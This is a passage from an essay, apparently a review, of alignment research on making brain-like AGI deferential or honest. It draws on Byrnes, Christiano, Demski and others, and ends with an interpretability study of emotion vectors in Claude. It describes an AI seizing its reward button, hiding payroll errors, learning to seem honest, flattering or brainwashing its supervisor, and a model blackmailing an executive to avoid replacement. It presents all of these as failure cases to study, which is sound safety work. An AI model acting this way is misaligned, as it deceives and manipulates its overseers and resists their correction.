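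That helps only until the AGI understands the button well enough to go after it directly. If it took control of the button and pressed it once a second, it would collect 86,400 presses a day. Fixing bugs would then be a poor use of its time, and leaving Hugh free to take the button back would be a risk. The reward function doesn't refer to Hugh or what he wants.

Programmers could instead base the reward on Hugh's spoken approval. One classifier would check that the speaker is Hugh, and another would set the reward by scoring how pleased he sounds, from −1 to +1. For written approval, the code could check Hugh's login and read a rating. The reward would then depend on Hugh, but only through his reactions.

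In the payroll example, the AGI's account of its work now affects its reward. If it tells Hugh about the forty earlier payments, he might thank it wearily and produce a score of 0.2. If it leaves them out, he might say "great!" and produce 0.9. Hugh would want to know about the payments, but the reward signal trains the AGI not to mention them.

Byrnes expects this to happen in general. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that Hugh will express approval on every occasion when he approves, but that not all of those occasions will involve honesty. Byrnes also doubts that the AGI would learn to earn approval honestly before it learns to cheat, so programmers may not be able to stop the training in between. He thinks "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty, because it helps the AGI predict how the other person will react a moment later.

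Harms gives a similar warning about a thumbs-up. During training, a thumbs-up may be a good sign that the AI did what people wanted. An AI that later gained power over the world might still care about thumbs-ups for their own sake, even while people begged it to stop. He compares this to people using birth control. The desire for sex evolved because it led to children, but people kept the desire after technology separated the two, and they don't care about its evolutionary purpose even though they understand it.

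### Approval that nobody has to give

Christiano's *Approval directed agents* describes a way to use approval without making the AI seek it. An agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh usually doesn't rate anything, so Arthur acts on predicted ratings.

In the payroll bug case, Arthur would ask how Hugh would rate hiding the duplicates if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Hugh would presumably rate it badly, so Arthur would do the repair and report the forty payments. Hugh's disappointment at the news would not count against this choice. Arthur would also have no reason to lower Hugh's standards, because he isn't trying to raise Hugh's future ratings.

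Hugh might still approve of some bad actions because he misunderstood them, and an agent that maximized his approval might find those actions and take them. Christiano proposes making the agent's internal reasoning approval-directed too. Hugh would disapprove of the agent searching for his mistakes, so it wouldn't search for them.

Even then, poorly chosen ratings can lead Arthur to take dangerous risks. Christiano imagines that Arthur sees a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh would give the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. One remedy is for Hugh to give a very low rating to driving onto a bridge that collapses. With a rating of −1,000, a number chosen here for illustration, the expected rating of driving falls to 0.99 − 10, or about −9, and Arthur stops. Another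 remedy is for Hugh to rate the decision by what Arthur knew when he made it.

Christiano's easiest case assumes that programmers have a system that can answer questions in plain language. The code would query it for how Hugh would rate each action, then choose the action with the highest rating. A brain-like AGI has no such system in its reward function, so the programmers would have to make the AGI care about its own prediction of Hugh's judgment rather than about Hugh's smile. Adding a separate language model to rate actions would help with those the model could see and understand, but it would also give the AGI a reason to look for the model's mistakes.

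Byrnes takes the idea of approval-directed agents seriously. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he describes agents that wouldn't lie to their supervisors because the supervisors wouldn't want them to, and warns that this "sounds much simpler than it is". He is more skeptical of the algorithms Christiano proposed for building them.

### Looking inside the system, or using a formula

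Programmers might train a detector on the AGI's internal concepts instead of relying on outward signs of approval. They would look for the pattern that means "Hugh wants this" and reward plans that activate it. In a discussion under *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes lists finding this pattern as one of several obstacles to making an agent learn a person's wishes and adopt them. Another is wireheading, where the agent satisfies the signal instead of the wish. A third is "fully updated deference", which affects agents that defer because they are unsure what the person wants. Once such an agent has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.

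The detector would also need labelled examples of what Hugh wants, and Byrnes expects problems whether or not the programmers keep adding them. If they do, new technology will eventually create situations where the labels are wrong. If they stop, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing until its old training no longer means what it used to.

A formula might remove the need for labels. The reward function could calculate how much Hugh's choices affect what happens and reward the AGI for increasing that effect. But the code would still have to find Hugh in the world-model, and it would need a rule for when a change in his wishes counts as manipulation. Harms proposed such a formula and later withdrew it after realizing that it gave the AI an incentive to ruin the world.

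### Whether rough deference corrects itself

These signals would probably give an AGI only a rough version of deference, but Christiano argues that this may be enough. An agent normally wants to build successors that share its own preferences, so if it starts with a distorted copy of Hugh's preferences, it will pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead wants successors that share Hugh's preferences, even where its own copy is wrong. It may not know exactly what Hugh wants, but it can tell that he would want the copy to be more accurate, so it helps him improve it.

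Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that many starting points lead to the same acceptable result. He contrasts walking on a balance beam, where any slip means a fall, with walking along the bottom of a ravine. In *Act based agents*, he adds that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. He also expects agents to predict their supervisors better as they get smarter.

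Yudkowsky has suggested that such judgments only look easy to humans. Christiano replies that it is easier to tell whether a plan would mislead someone than to invent a deceptive plan. He admits that his argument is "not at all formal", that some small errors in an AI's design would still lead to disaster, and that corrigibility learned from examples could fail in unfamiliar situations.

Herd also expects a basin, but mostly because of what the supervisor does. Hugh could tell the AGI to be truthful, ask how it would interpret various commands, and re-engineer it if he disliked the answers, repeating this as it got smarter. This takes time, and Herd assumes months or years would pass between roughly human-level and superhuman AI. Byrnes expects a much sharper jump with brain-like AGI, so he has less reason to count on these repairs.

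Byrnes also doubts that the AGI would help keep itself corrigible. In the *Notes*, his pessimist calls the basin "wishful thinking" and can't see how it applies to brain-like AGI. In an earlier exchange with other researchers, Byrnes argued that if programmers could measure corrigibility perfectly, they could keep training the AGI toward a better score. Otherwise, the AGI has to notice when its own motives drift, and the drift may affect its ability to notice or its desire to correct it.

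Byrnes illustrated this with an imagined AGI that is devoted to its supervisor. It learns how much she loves her best friend and comes to care about the friend too. Then it considers what it would do if she tried to hurt the friend, and decides to obey her in everything except that. It has stopped being corrigible without intending to. Another researcher replied that any goal can drift like this. Byrnes agreed, but said that people were relying on corrigibility to solve the problem of drift, and he didn't think it did.

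A further difficulty is that a brain-like AGI's critic keeps learning from reward. If the reward is Hugh's praise, training will keep pushing the AGI's desires toward praise, even if it started with something closer to deference. An AGI that already cared about deference might warn Hugh and ask him to write a better reward function, which is how Christiano hopes the basin would work. But it would have to do this before the praise changed what it wanted.

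Harms once relied on the basin argument too but has become less confident in it. Two AIs can be almost equally corrigible and have very different designs, so making a nearly corrigible AI corrigible might require building a new mind rather than adjusting the old one. Harms also worries that developers would remove the visible signs of a problem and think they had solved it. Harms thinks testing would help much more if developers had a good theory of how minds work.

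### Sycophancy or brainwashing

Byrnes's main objection to a deferential AGI, as he put it in July 2026, is that it will be sycophantic if it wants people's immediate approval and will brainwash them if it wants their eventual approval, since controlling what they think is the surest way to get it.

To stop the AGI from hiding payroll errors, Hugh could wait a year before judging its work. He might well discover the hidden errors by then, but the AGI would also have a year to delete complaints, blame the accountant and influence his opinion of it. Byrnes doesn't think it would help to give the AGI a self-image as a helpful assistant if its idea of helpfulness came from most people. Most people don't find it helpful when somebody refuses to "agree to disagree" and keeps pressing them about a mistake.

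Byrnes's optimist replies that a sycophantic AGI could still be useful for tasks that people can check. The payroll repair is one such task, provided Hugh looks at the bank records as well as the report. Byrnes is more concerned with questions such as how to protect the world from a misaligned superintelligence. Experts disagree about the answer, so some of them must already be wrong, and an AGI that wanted to please them could presumably convince them of other wrong answers. Byrnes's pessimist doubts that any task that could prevent such a catastrophe would be easy to check.

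The optimist then suggests having AGIs debate each other in front of a human judge. Byrnes earlier dismissed debate because ruthless AGIs would want to subvert the setup and escape, but AGIs that were merely eager to please might not. The pessimist answers that wanting the judge to feel helped is different from wanting to win the argument, so the debate would fail for another reason.

Christiano's hypothetical agent, Arthur, is a better solution. Arthur is guided by how his human overseer, Hugh, would judge an action after thinking it over. He never has to obtain that judgment, now or later, so he has no motive to flatter or brainwash Hugh. The programmer still has to get a brain-like AGI to care about a hypothetical judgment, and none of the simple signals does that.

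It also limits what the AGI can do. Christiano says Arthur would play the chess moves Hugh thinks are good, not the moves that are good, and that agents like this have only as much foresight as their users. He would raise the limit by giving Hugh other AI assistants and by imagining that Hugh has much more time to think when giving his rating. Byrnes isn't confident that an AGI that learned what a particular person wanted right now, and then wanted the same thing, would greatly reduce the danger from superintelligence.

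Byrnes concludes that aiming for corrigibility "seems strictly worse and harder" than the plan he currently favors, building a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" AGI. It would hate being confused, enjoy working things out, and keep telling people what it found even when they didn't want to hear it. He would try to build it from modified human social instincts and an innate dislike of confusion. He says he hates this plan too and expects it to fail, but the others he can think of seem even worse.

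The verdict therefore compares deference with truth-seeking, not with human social drives in general. An AGI with an ordinary human wish for approval might flatter Hugh just as readily. Another objection in the dialogue, unrelated to writing the code, is that a deferential AGI helps people with whatever they were already doing, and few of them are trying to protect the world from superintelligence. Elsewhere in the essay, Byrnes says he is "much more pessimistic" about the controlled-AGI path than about starting from human social instincts, but he leaves that path out of scope and doesn't argue the point there.

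## Deference by way of the human wish for approval

Christiano's Arthur acts on how his overseer would judge an action, even if the overseer never judges it. A reward triggered by a button or a smile would not teach a brain-like AGI to do that. People sometimes do something similar. Someone who takes pride in honesty may refuse to lie because a person they admire would think badly of it, even if that person will never find out. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes suggests that this kind of pride could show how to build an agent like Arthur. If so, the prosocial and deferential drives may share circuitry. Programmers could try to get deference from Approval Reward, the part of the human reward function that makes people care what others feel about them.

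Byrnes had already argued, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), that deference seems natural to people because of Approval Reward. Christiano has said that normal people trying to help some creatures would change tactics if the creatures really disliked the help. Byrnes agrees, but expects an AGI without Approval Reward to carry on regardless.

Byrnes makes the same argument about accepting correction. An AGI that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep that goal, since cancer is less likely to be cured if the AGI drops it. People mostly don't guard their goals like this. Byrnes thinks their wishes about what to want come largely from what would impress their friends and idols, who may well admire someone for changing their mind.

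### Two kinds of wireheading

An agent wireheads when it tampers with whatever produces its reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski separates an easy version of this problem from a hard one.

In the easy version, the agent tampers with code. Suppose a program scores an AGI by how many people it pays correctly. An AGI that wants the program to print high numbers in the future could rewrite it to print a million. The solution is to have the AGI score each plan with the current program. A plan that corrects ten payments then gets 10, while a plan that only rewrites the program gets 0 because it corrects none. Demski calls such an AGI an observation-utility agent. Byrnes thinks people are roughly like this too, since many would refuse to wirehead.

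In the hard version of the problem, the agent tampers with a person. Suppose the program scores plans by how pleased Hugh, the supervisor, will be afterwards. Brainwashing him would leave him pleased, so even the present program gives that plan a high score. The solution, which Demski credits to Christiano's approval-directed agents, is to have the present Hugh judge the plan, because he has not been brainwashed and would be appalled by it.

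It can be hard to keep the judgment in the present, though. One version of Arthur in *Approval directed agents* learns from ratings that Hugh sometimes enters after the fact. Christiano says a clever enough Arthur would realize that "approval" means whatever Hugh will enter later, but would still make no effort to manipulate him. He also notes that Hugh's rating will depend partly on what Arthur does now. An action could therefore get a high predicted rating by changing Hugh's opinion of it. Christiano finds this version promising but would not want to use it when the stakes are high.

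### Alex and Hugh

Byrnes's human example is Alex, who takes pride in his honesty. Byrnes assumes that Alex got this pride from at least one person he greatly admires, also called Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise, and he might be able to impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But as Alex considers the plan, he imagines what Hugh would think of it now. He imagines that Hugh would be disgusted, so the plan feels bad and he drops it.

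Approval Reward produces the bad feeling. Alex's short-term predictors can trigger it when he merely imagines Hugh being displeased, so the negative reward arrives while he is still considering the plan. The imagined Hugh therefore fills the role that Demski's solution gives to the present human, and the real Hugh does not have to know about the plan.

A reward button would not have this effect. If a programmer secretly pressed one whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes expects the robot would develop a "desire to be noticed following the rules" and be deceptive and ruthless underneath. The programmer can reward only behavior they notice, whereas Approval Reward responds to Alex's thoughts, including any plan to tell a lie nobody would detect.

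Byrnes thinks this happens thousands of times a day in most people and shapes how they see themselves. They come to see the desires their idols would admire as their own, and many of their other desires as mere urges, such as an unwanted craving for candy. An AGI with Approval Reward might also favor the desires its idols would admire over its urges. Byrnes expects this could change its behavior a lot, perhaps more than it changes people's, because an AGI would have more ways to modify itself.

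Byrnes notes that Alex might still deceive Hugh if other motives outweighed pride. To apply the example to an AGI, he would replace Alex with the AGI, the admired Hugh with the AGI's supervisor, and honesty with a broader set of traits that includes loyalty, obedience and forthrightness.

### What the imagined Hugh gets wrong

The AGI needs an imagined Hugh because the real one could never evaluate its plans fast enough. A person who considers one plan per second for 16 hours a day considers about 21 million a year. Byrnes thinks an AGI would have to do many person-years of work to make much difference to the danger from AI, which would mean evaluating billions or trillions of plans. Hugh would also have trouble understanding even one plan, since the AGI would form it from its own unlabelled concepts.

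Demski asks how anyone could trust a learned model of Hugh's judgment. Alex acts on what he believes Hugh values, and he may be wrong. If the AGI came to believe Hugh would rather not hear bad news, it could leave the forty double payments out of its payroll report and feel proud of having been tactful.

Christiano expects approval-directed agents to fail gently. If Hugh rated actions carelessly out of apathy, he would get a half-hearted agent, not a malicious one, and would probably notice. This is less reassuring for an AGI modeled on Alex, who wants many things besides approval. An AGI with several drives could benefit from imagining a more lenient Hugh.

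One reader of *6 reasons* described doing this deliberately, by replacing the imagined person whose approval they wanted with a fictional character they chose. The reader had been "pathologically selfless" and began to feel proud of doing things that benefited themselves. They also said that the deaths of loved ones had barely affected them since. This is one person's account, but it suggests that people can still feel pride after the imagined judge has changed.

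Another reader pointed out that an AGI might be able to edit its own mind, which people can't do. Byrnes replied that he had "strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work on AGI", although he had no proof that it must fail. A commenter on the Alex essay suggested that an AGI might seek approval from its own copies instead of from people.

Demski's other concern is that such an agent may not be able to compete with systems that plan ahead. Byrnes illustrates this with an AGI that is inventing nanotechnology and wonders about "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a term Byrnes made up. Hugh doesn't know what it means, so the imagined Hugh doesn't either. The same commenter suggested rewarding the AGI for explanations that the imagined Hugh could follow. The imagined Hugh could then reject any plan that still made no sense to him, though he might reject some good ones too.

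A remark by Byrnes in the same discussion suggests a different answer. A physicist might do string theory in a way that she imagines Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of. Neither can judge string theory, but imagining their approval can affect whether she reports her results honestly. An AGI could likewise imagine Hugh judging its conduct and rely on its other abilities for the physics. If it foresaw that an experiment might kill people, it could imagine his horror, but imagining him would not help it notice a danger it had missed.

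### Two routes to pride

Programmers would also need to control what the AGI takes pride in. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob could become a proud wine connoisseur.

On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favorite celebrities admire people who know about wine. He gets Approval Reward when he talks about wine with his friends, and later when he imagines what they would think of him. On the "desire-first" route, Bob already loves drinking wine. He gets excited when other people share his enthusiasm, and starts to admire them. Approval Reward then makes him proud to be someone they would admire.

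Byrnes thinks something else may also contribute to the desire-first route. He used to explain it as Bob mistakenly assuming that other people like whatever he likes. A smart AGI would probably correct that mistake, and its pride might then fade. Byrnes now leans toward some kind of "cross-talk" between thoughts, which would be more likely to last because it does not depend on a false belief. He is still quite uncertain about this, but considers it very important to work out.

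Programmers have much less control over which of Hugh's opinions the AGI learns to care about than over whose approval it wants, which limits the person-first route even though it seems the obvious one for deference. If Hugh praises 100 of the AGI's reports, of which 70 are honest and 30 only seem honest, then "seems honest to Hugh" fits all 100 cases and "is honest" fits only 70. Byrnes therefore expects the AGI to learn to seem honest first, as with direct praise. Its motivation would be closer to an ordinary desire for status than to Alex's pride.

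Byrnes therefore favors the desire-first route, starting from an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. These drives alone would not make an AGI safe, since avoiding confusion helps with almost any goal. But he thinks they can grow into pride in being honest and clear with other people, as he believes happened to him. Compassion may develop similarly, with people learning that it is good to have compassionate people around and then taking pride in being compassionate themselves.

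He acknowledges that he may like this idea partly because the AGI would resemble him. He also says he would never have proposed it if he had known a lot about AI but nothing about people. His pessimist calls it a "Rube Goldberg plan" and doubts that it would survive new technology or self-modification. His optimist is encouraged that studying people led to an idea he would otherwise have missed, and wonders whether there is a simpler version that nobody has found.

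### An AGI that wants to find things out

Byrnes would use the desire-first route to build the "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" AGI that he prefers to a corrigible one. He imagines that one group already has brain-like AGI and others are probably a few months to two years behind. The AGI could read every book and website but not change them. It would mostly work on how to protect the world from an out-of-control superintelligence, and would discuss the options with people. Its main aim would not be to please them or follow their instructions.

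Byrnes thinks people would accept this plan fairly easily, because the AGI would not do anything objectionable. Even programmers who dismiss the risk of extinction might be willing to ask the AGI how future AI will affect the world.

To build it, programmers would have to specify at least four things:

- **A reward for resolving confusion.** The *Notes* do not give a formula for this.
- **A way to identify human feelings in the AGI's world-model.** Byrnes leans toward having programmers find and label the concepts after the AGI has learned them from watching people. This would be easier with a detailed model of human emotions, which nobody has.
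- **A reason to pay attention to people.** Without one, the AGI might rarely think about how they feel, so it would get little Approval Reward.
- **A link between its love of understanding and its pride.** This is the part that may depend on cross-talk. Byrnes does not know whether the AGI would need human-like emotions of its own for it to work.

He would still have the AGI talk with real people and care about their approval, even though this could encourage flattery. It needs to want to share its ideas with them, and he thinks a wish for approval can also have good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness.

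The plan could fail even if the AGI turned out as intended. The AGI might be wrong or stumped, since disagreeable nerds, as Byrnes points out, "sure don't agree on everything". Or it might be right and people might ignore it. Byrnes expects protecting the world to take drastic and unpopular action, and doubts that people would trust an AGI enough to take it. A record of successful forecasts might help. Great skill at persuasion might too, but that skill would make a misaligned AGI more dangerous.

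The AGI would also have to care about the future enough to concentrate on what was important, but not so much that it would escape and deal with the problem itself. Byrnes tentatively thinks there is a safe level of concern between these, because some people seem to have it. This part of the plan still depends on something like deference. A dislike of confusion gives the AGI no reason to leave the final decision to people, so that reason would have to come from its social drives.

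### Approval without feedback

The researcher Wei Dai questioned the Alex essay on this point, because if an AGI acts on imagined approval, nothing corrects the imagined person's opinions when they drift away from what is good. He couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive was the approval of fictional or historical characters, and he thought people in those fields mostly wanted approval from other living people.

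He also suggested that the smartest people, such as the mathematicians John von Neumann and Terence Tao, may choose mathematics because others can check their work. If human approval works poorly in fields where answers are hard to check, its effect on people is weak evidence that it would work for an AGI. This is a particular problem for the truth-seeking AGI, which would spend much of its time on strategy.

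Byrnes replied that if a few people sometimes act on pride, then brains can do it, and he can try to find out how. He was not interested in what people "mainly" do. He believes that some people stick to their self-image even when they are sure nobody will find out, or when the people they care about most will despise them for it. He compared his approach to that of the Wright brothers, who learned from soaring birds but built a plane that didn't look like a bird.

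This answers the doubt about whether such a motive exists, but not the one about what keeps it accurate. Hugh could correct the imagined Hugh by reacting to what the AGI does. But those reactions would also teach the AGI to seem honest, so there is a risk in giving either more feedback or less. In the *Notes*, Byrnes says that if he has to choose, he would mostly keep the feedback coming, as happens with people. He hopes the AGI would use foresight to protect the values it already had.

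### Good conduct and the chance of getting caught

People may behave well partly because others could catch them misbehaving, and a superintelligent AI would have much less to fear. Byrnes wavered for a long time over how seriously to take this concern, and he presents both sides in another dialogue between his pessimist and his optimist.

The pessimist starts with the theory that people mostly act to gain prestige. He argues that a superintelligence with that motive would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. He adds that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, Byrnes imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A sufficiently powerful AI could find lies that nobody would ever detect, so the prospect of shame would not deter it.

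The optimist replies that wanting prestige is only part of what Approval Reward produces. People also want to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, and a cartoon character can't be brainwashed into approving of them. The pessimist points out that some people write fan fiction in which their hero compliments them, but the optimist says this is very uncommon.

The pessimist then argues that pride may depend on occasional contact with reality, since people's behavior deteriorates when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, saying that he held great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed "pretty sane and humble". But Lee could have lost power, so his example is weak evidence about how a ruler whom nobody could remove would behave. The optimist also hopes that programmers could find whatever makes people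 need this contact and adjust it in an AGI, but the pessimist doubts it.

The optimist's best evidence is how Byrnes feels about lying and about disagreeing with people in public. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but he is hardly bothered by public disagreement that he knows will annoy people, as long as he is confident that he is right. This suggests that he cares more about being honest and correct than about avoiding disapproval. One commenter suggested instead that being right may come with some expectation that others will eventually agree, in which case Byrnes would still be seeking approval, only later.

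Both sides agree that fear of getting caught is not enough. A ruthless AGI with that fear would wait until it had a very good plan. This also makes an AGI's motive hard to test, because one that was proud of its honesty and one that was afraid of getting caught could behave identically as long as people could catch them.

Byrnes concludes pride can survive extreme differences in power, but that this is "not automatic" and requires the right setup. He hopes the desire-first route could provide it. In reply to Wei Dai, he said the Alex essay contained no plan for making AGI safe and that he had none. The later *Notes* favor the truth-seeking AGI but describe it as "very very far short" of a worked-out plan. Such a plan would need a list of its assumptions and a way to test each one.

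## Connecting a reward to concepts the system has learned for itself

Sympathy, pride and deference all require the reward function to respond to certain thoughts, such as the thought that Hugh is upset. The AGI will build these thoughts from its own unlabelled concepts. Some concepts come with a signal that can train a predictor to find them, but others don't, and this is where prosocial and deferential drives begin to differ in how hard they are to specify.

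### Geese and boots

Baby geese solve a simple version of the problem. A gosling will follow an object it saw between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. The object is nearly always its mother, but goslings separated from their mothers have followed boots and boxes. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes uses this behavior, called filial imprinting, to show how innate circuitry could connect to something an animal has learned. He finds his explanation plausible but hasn't read enough of the research on geese to know whether it is correct.

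In this explanation, the optic tectum, a part of the bird's brain that does simple image processing, runs a crude test during the critical hours for anything that looks like a mother. When something passes the test, the tectum sends a training signal to a short-term predictor, which learns to give a high score to whatever the gosling is seeing. After the critical hours, the error signal stays at zero, so the predictor stops learning but keeps producing scores. The genome laid down the predictor's output connection in advance, so other innate circuits can use the scores to reward the gosling for being near its mother and for planning to get there.

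A crude test is enough, and the genome doesn't have to describe any particular goose, because a newly hatched gosling usually has its mother in view. The solution therefore depends on the gosling's surroundings as much as on its circuitry. Programmers could do something similar by training a predictor while Hugh is the only person in the room and then freezing it.

One reader objected that the gosling's other concepts keep changing after the predictor freezes, so the predictor's scores should become less accurate, and thought an AGI's predictors would have to keep learning. Byrnes replied that they would have no independent signal to learn from. A predictor could be trained on its own confident guesses as if they were correct, for example by counting any score above 95% as 100%. This might keep the predictor fixed on the real mother, or it might gradually make the predictor respond to patterns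 in noise. Byrnes also thought that brains might not have this problem, since they are less prone than artificial networks to lose old knowledge when they learn something new.

The same essay explains young children's fear of strangers without assuming that the brain has a stranger detector. The child's brainstem detects an adult and triggers fear unless the child's predictors predict safety or comfort. When a stranger first visits, the predictors make no particular prediction, so the child is scared. If the stranger stays and plays nicely, the fear fades and the predictors learn to predict a pleasant time. By the third visit, the child is relaxed. A programmer might hope that "supervisor" could be defined just as simply.

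### Whether evolution built the concepts in

Many evolutionary psychologists would say that the brain doesn't need such tricks because evolution equipped it with modules, specialized circuits that already contain some knowledge of things like kinship or status. Byrnes admits that they could be right, in which case he would have to give up the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

The desire for admiration is a good test because it seems both innate and abstract. Byrnes would be much happier to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that an obscure bureaucrat does, even if the bureaucrat could do more for his career. Children want admiration from a very young age, often even when it gets them nothing. The desire also varies a lot from person to person, as sensitivity to pain does. Byrnes takes this as evidence of an innate circuit. Someone who believes in modules could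 cite the same evidence, since the brain must contain something that responds to admiration.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues against innate access to such concepts in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He starts from the same problem as Byrnes, that programmers who want an AI to value trees can't know before training which circuits will represent trees. He infers that the genome can't directly specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about their family, about cheating on their partner or about seeking power, or whether they think someone else has higher status. It could specify a detector for cute faces, because signals from the eye arrive at predictable places.

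Even if people's concepts also form in predictable places, Turner thinks people born blind are evidence against a circuit that finds the concept of a person by checking its usual location. Their brains develop very different functional areas, he argues, so such a circuit would miss the concept in them, and they would lose whatever concern for others depended on that circuit. Yet blind people do care about others. Turner first put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought at 4%, then raised it to 8% and later lowered it to 3%.

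A critic answered that evolution built the brain's older control circuits first and connected newer areas to them through signals from the body. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon activates old fear circuits. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this more, but asked for evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

The argument from blindness works against a circuit that reads from a fixed location in the brain, but it doesn't rule out Byrnes's proposal of a predictor that learns where to read from. In a blind person, voices and touch could train the predictor to respond to thoughts about people, wherever in the brain those thoughts occur. Byrnes and Turner therefore agree on the obstacle but disagree on how likely evolution is to have overcome it.

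If Turner is right, people come to care about each other without any circuit that detects thoughts about people. Sympathy would then lose much of its advantage over deference, because both would have to develop from simpler rewards and the right experiences. If the evolutionary psychologists are right, programmers who copied human drives might also have to copy a lot of built-in knowledge. Programmers could hope to write the innate reward circuitry, though not a description of everything an adult wants. One commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of Turner's wider theory, estimated that the circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode and the description millions or billions.

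### Distress and persuasion

Even if Byrnes is right that innate signals can train predictors to find learned concepts, the programmers still need a suitable signal for each concept. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he has ideas for making an AGI pursue goals that are simple or concrete, that come with an immediate sign of success, or that involve people's feelings. He doesn't know how to do this for a complicated goal described in words, such as what people would want if they knew more.

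Hugh's distress is a feeling, so it could qualify, but detecting that he has been talked out of something is much harder. Suppose Hugh learns about the forty double payments and wants to tell his boss, but decides not to after discussing it with the AGI. He would look relieved whether the AGI had shown him that his boss already knew or had exaggerated how much trouble he would be in.

| | "My supervisor is in distress" | "My supervisor was talked out of what he wanted" |
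|---|---|---|
| Can an innate detector start the learning? | Yes, by responding to crying, a strained voice or a grimace | No, because honest advice and manipulation can lead to the same words and expressions |
| Can the AGI's own feelings supply labels? | Yes, if it has an innate signal similar to distress | No, because being talked out of something can feel just like changing one's mind |
| How abstract is the concept? | It involves one person's feeling at one moment | It involves an earlier wish, a later wish and the reason for the change |
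| How would anyone notice a wrong label? | Hugh would probably soon say or show that he was fine | Hugh might sincerely approve of the result, so perhaps nobody would |

Signs of distress can be misleading too, since people hide distress and sometimes cry from happiness. But the AGI would see many examples and would usually find out soon afterwards if it had misjudged one. Some parts of deference are also easy to detect, such as Hugh saying "stop". Protecting his wishes from the AGI's influence is the hard part, and it would stay hard even if programmers could read every concept in the AGI's world-model, because people disagree about what counts as manipulation.

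### Three ways to find a concept

For emotions, the *Notes* list three options. The first is to copy the biological read-out, in which predictors learn from the AGI's own feelings and then respond to other people's. A version for deference would need an innate signal to learn from. Programmers might give the AGI something like frustration when its plans fail, so that it could recognize Hugh's frustration when it ignored his instructions. This would cover some cases of disobedience, but not the payroll conversation, because Hugh felt relieved afterward.

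The second option, which Byrnes leans toward, is for programmers to find and label the concepts using interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. This could work for any concept the AGI has, so it is the most promising of the three for deference. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes explored a version in which programmers would find the AGI's concept of human flourishing and edit the critic so that the AGI very strongly desires human flourishing.

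Byrnes doubts that such an AGI would trick itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge the trick by its present desires, as Demski's observation-utility agent would. The discussion also includes the remark that people fail to avoid such self-deception all the time.

It is harder to know whether the programmers have found the right concept. The pattern they label "human flourishing" might represent a person saying those words, perhaps in a video. "Hugh chose this freely" would be at least as easy to confuse with "Hugh says he chose this freely", since the two usually occur together. To separate them, the programmers would need examples in which Hugh said he chose freely but hadn't, and they would have to recognize those examples themselves.

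The third option is to build the concepts by hand. Byrnes guesses that this is "kinda incoherent", because the AGI still has to learn how each emotion relates to faces, voices and situations, which is harder than listing the emotions. For deference, even the list would be difficult to write.

Whichever option programmers choose, the AGI also has to use the concept at the right time. For emotions, the only plausible way Byrnes can think of is to copy humans by giving the AGI innate circuits that turn its attention to people. A deferential AGI would have to think about Hugh's wishes while planning its work, even when he was out of sight and had been silent for hours. A face detector would not help then unless a predictor had learned to take its place.

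### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Researchers have already used interpretability to find emotion concepts in a language model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, about a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the network's internal activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which gave a vector, or direction in the network's activity, for each emotion. They also removed the main patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text.

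The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, even though the user sounded just as happy.

Artificially strengthening or weakening these vectors also changed what the model did, so they affect behavior and don't merely accompany it. In one scenario, an early version of the model learned that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It used blackmail 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that this rose to 72% when the researchers pushed the model's activity toward desperation and away from calm, and fell to 0% when they pushed it the other way.

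The researchers had less success finding a lasting record of what a speaker felt, including feelings the speaker was hiding. They trained a classifier on dialogues to choose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On dialogues it hadn't seen, it was right 76% of the time when the speaker hid the emotion and 39% when the speaker simply talked about something neutral. On ordinary documents, it responded only weakly, and the passages that activated it most had little visible emotional content. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. A programmer who had tested the classifier only on similar dialogues might have put a faulty detector into a reward function.

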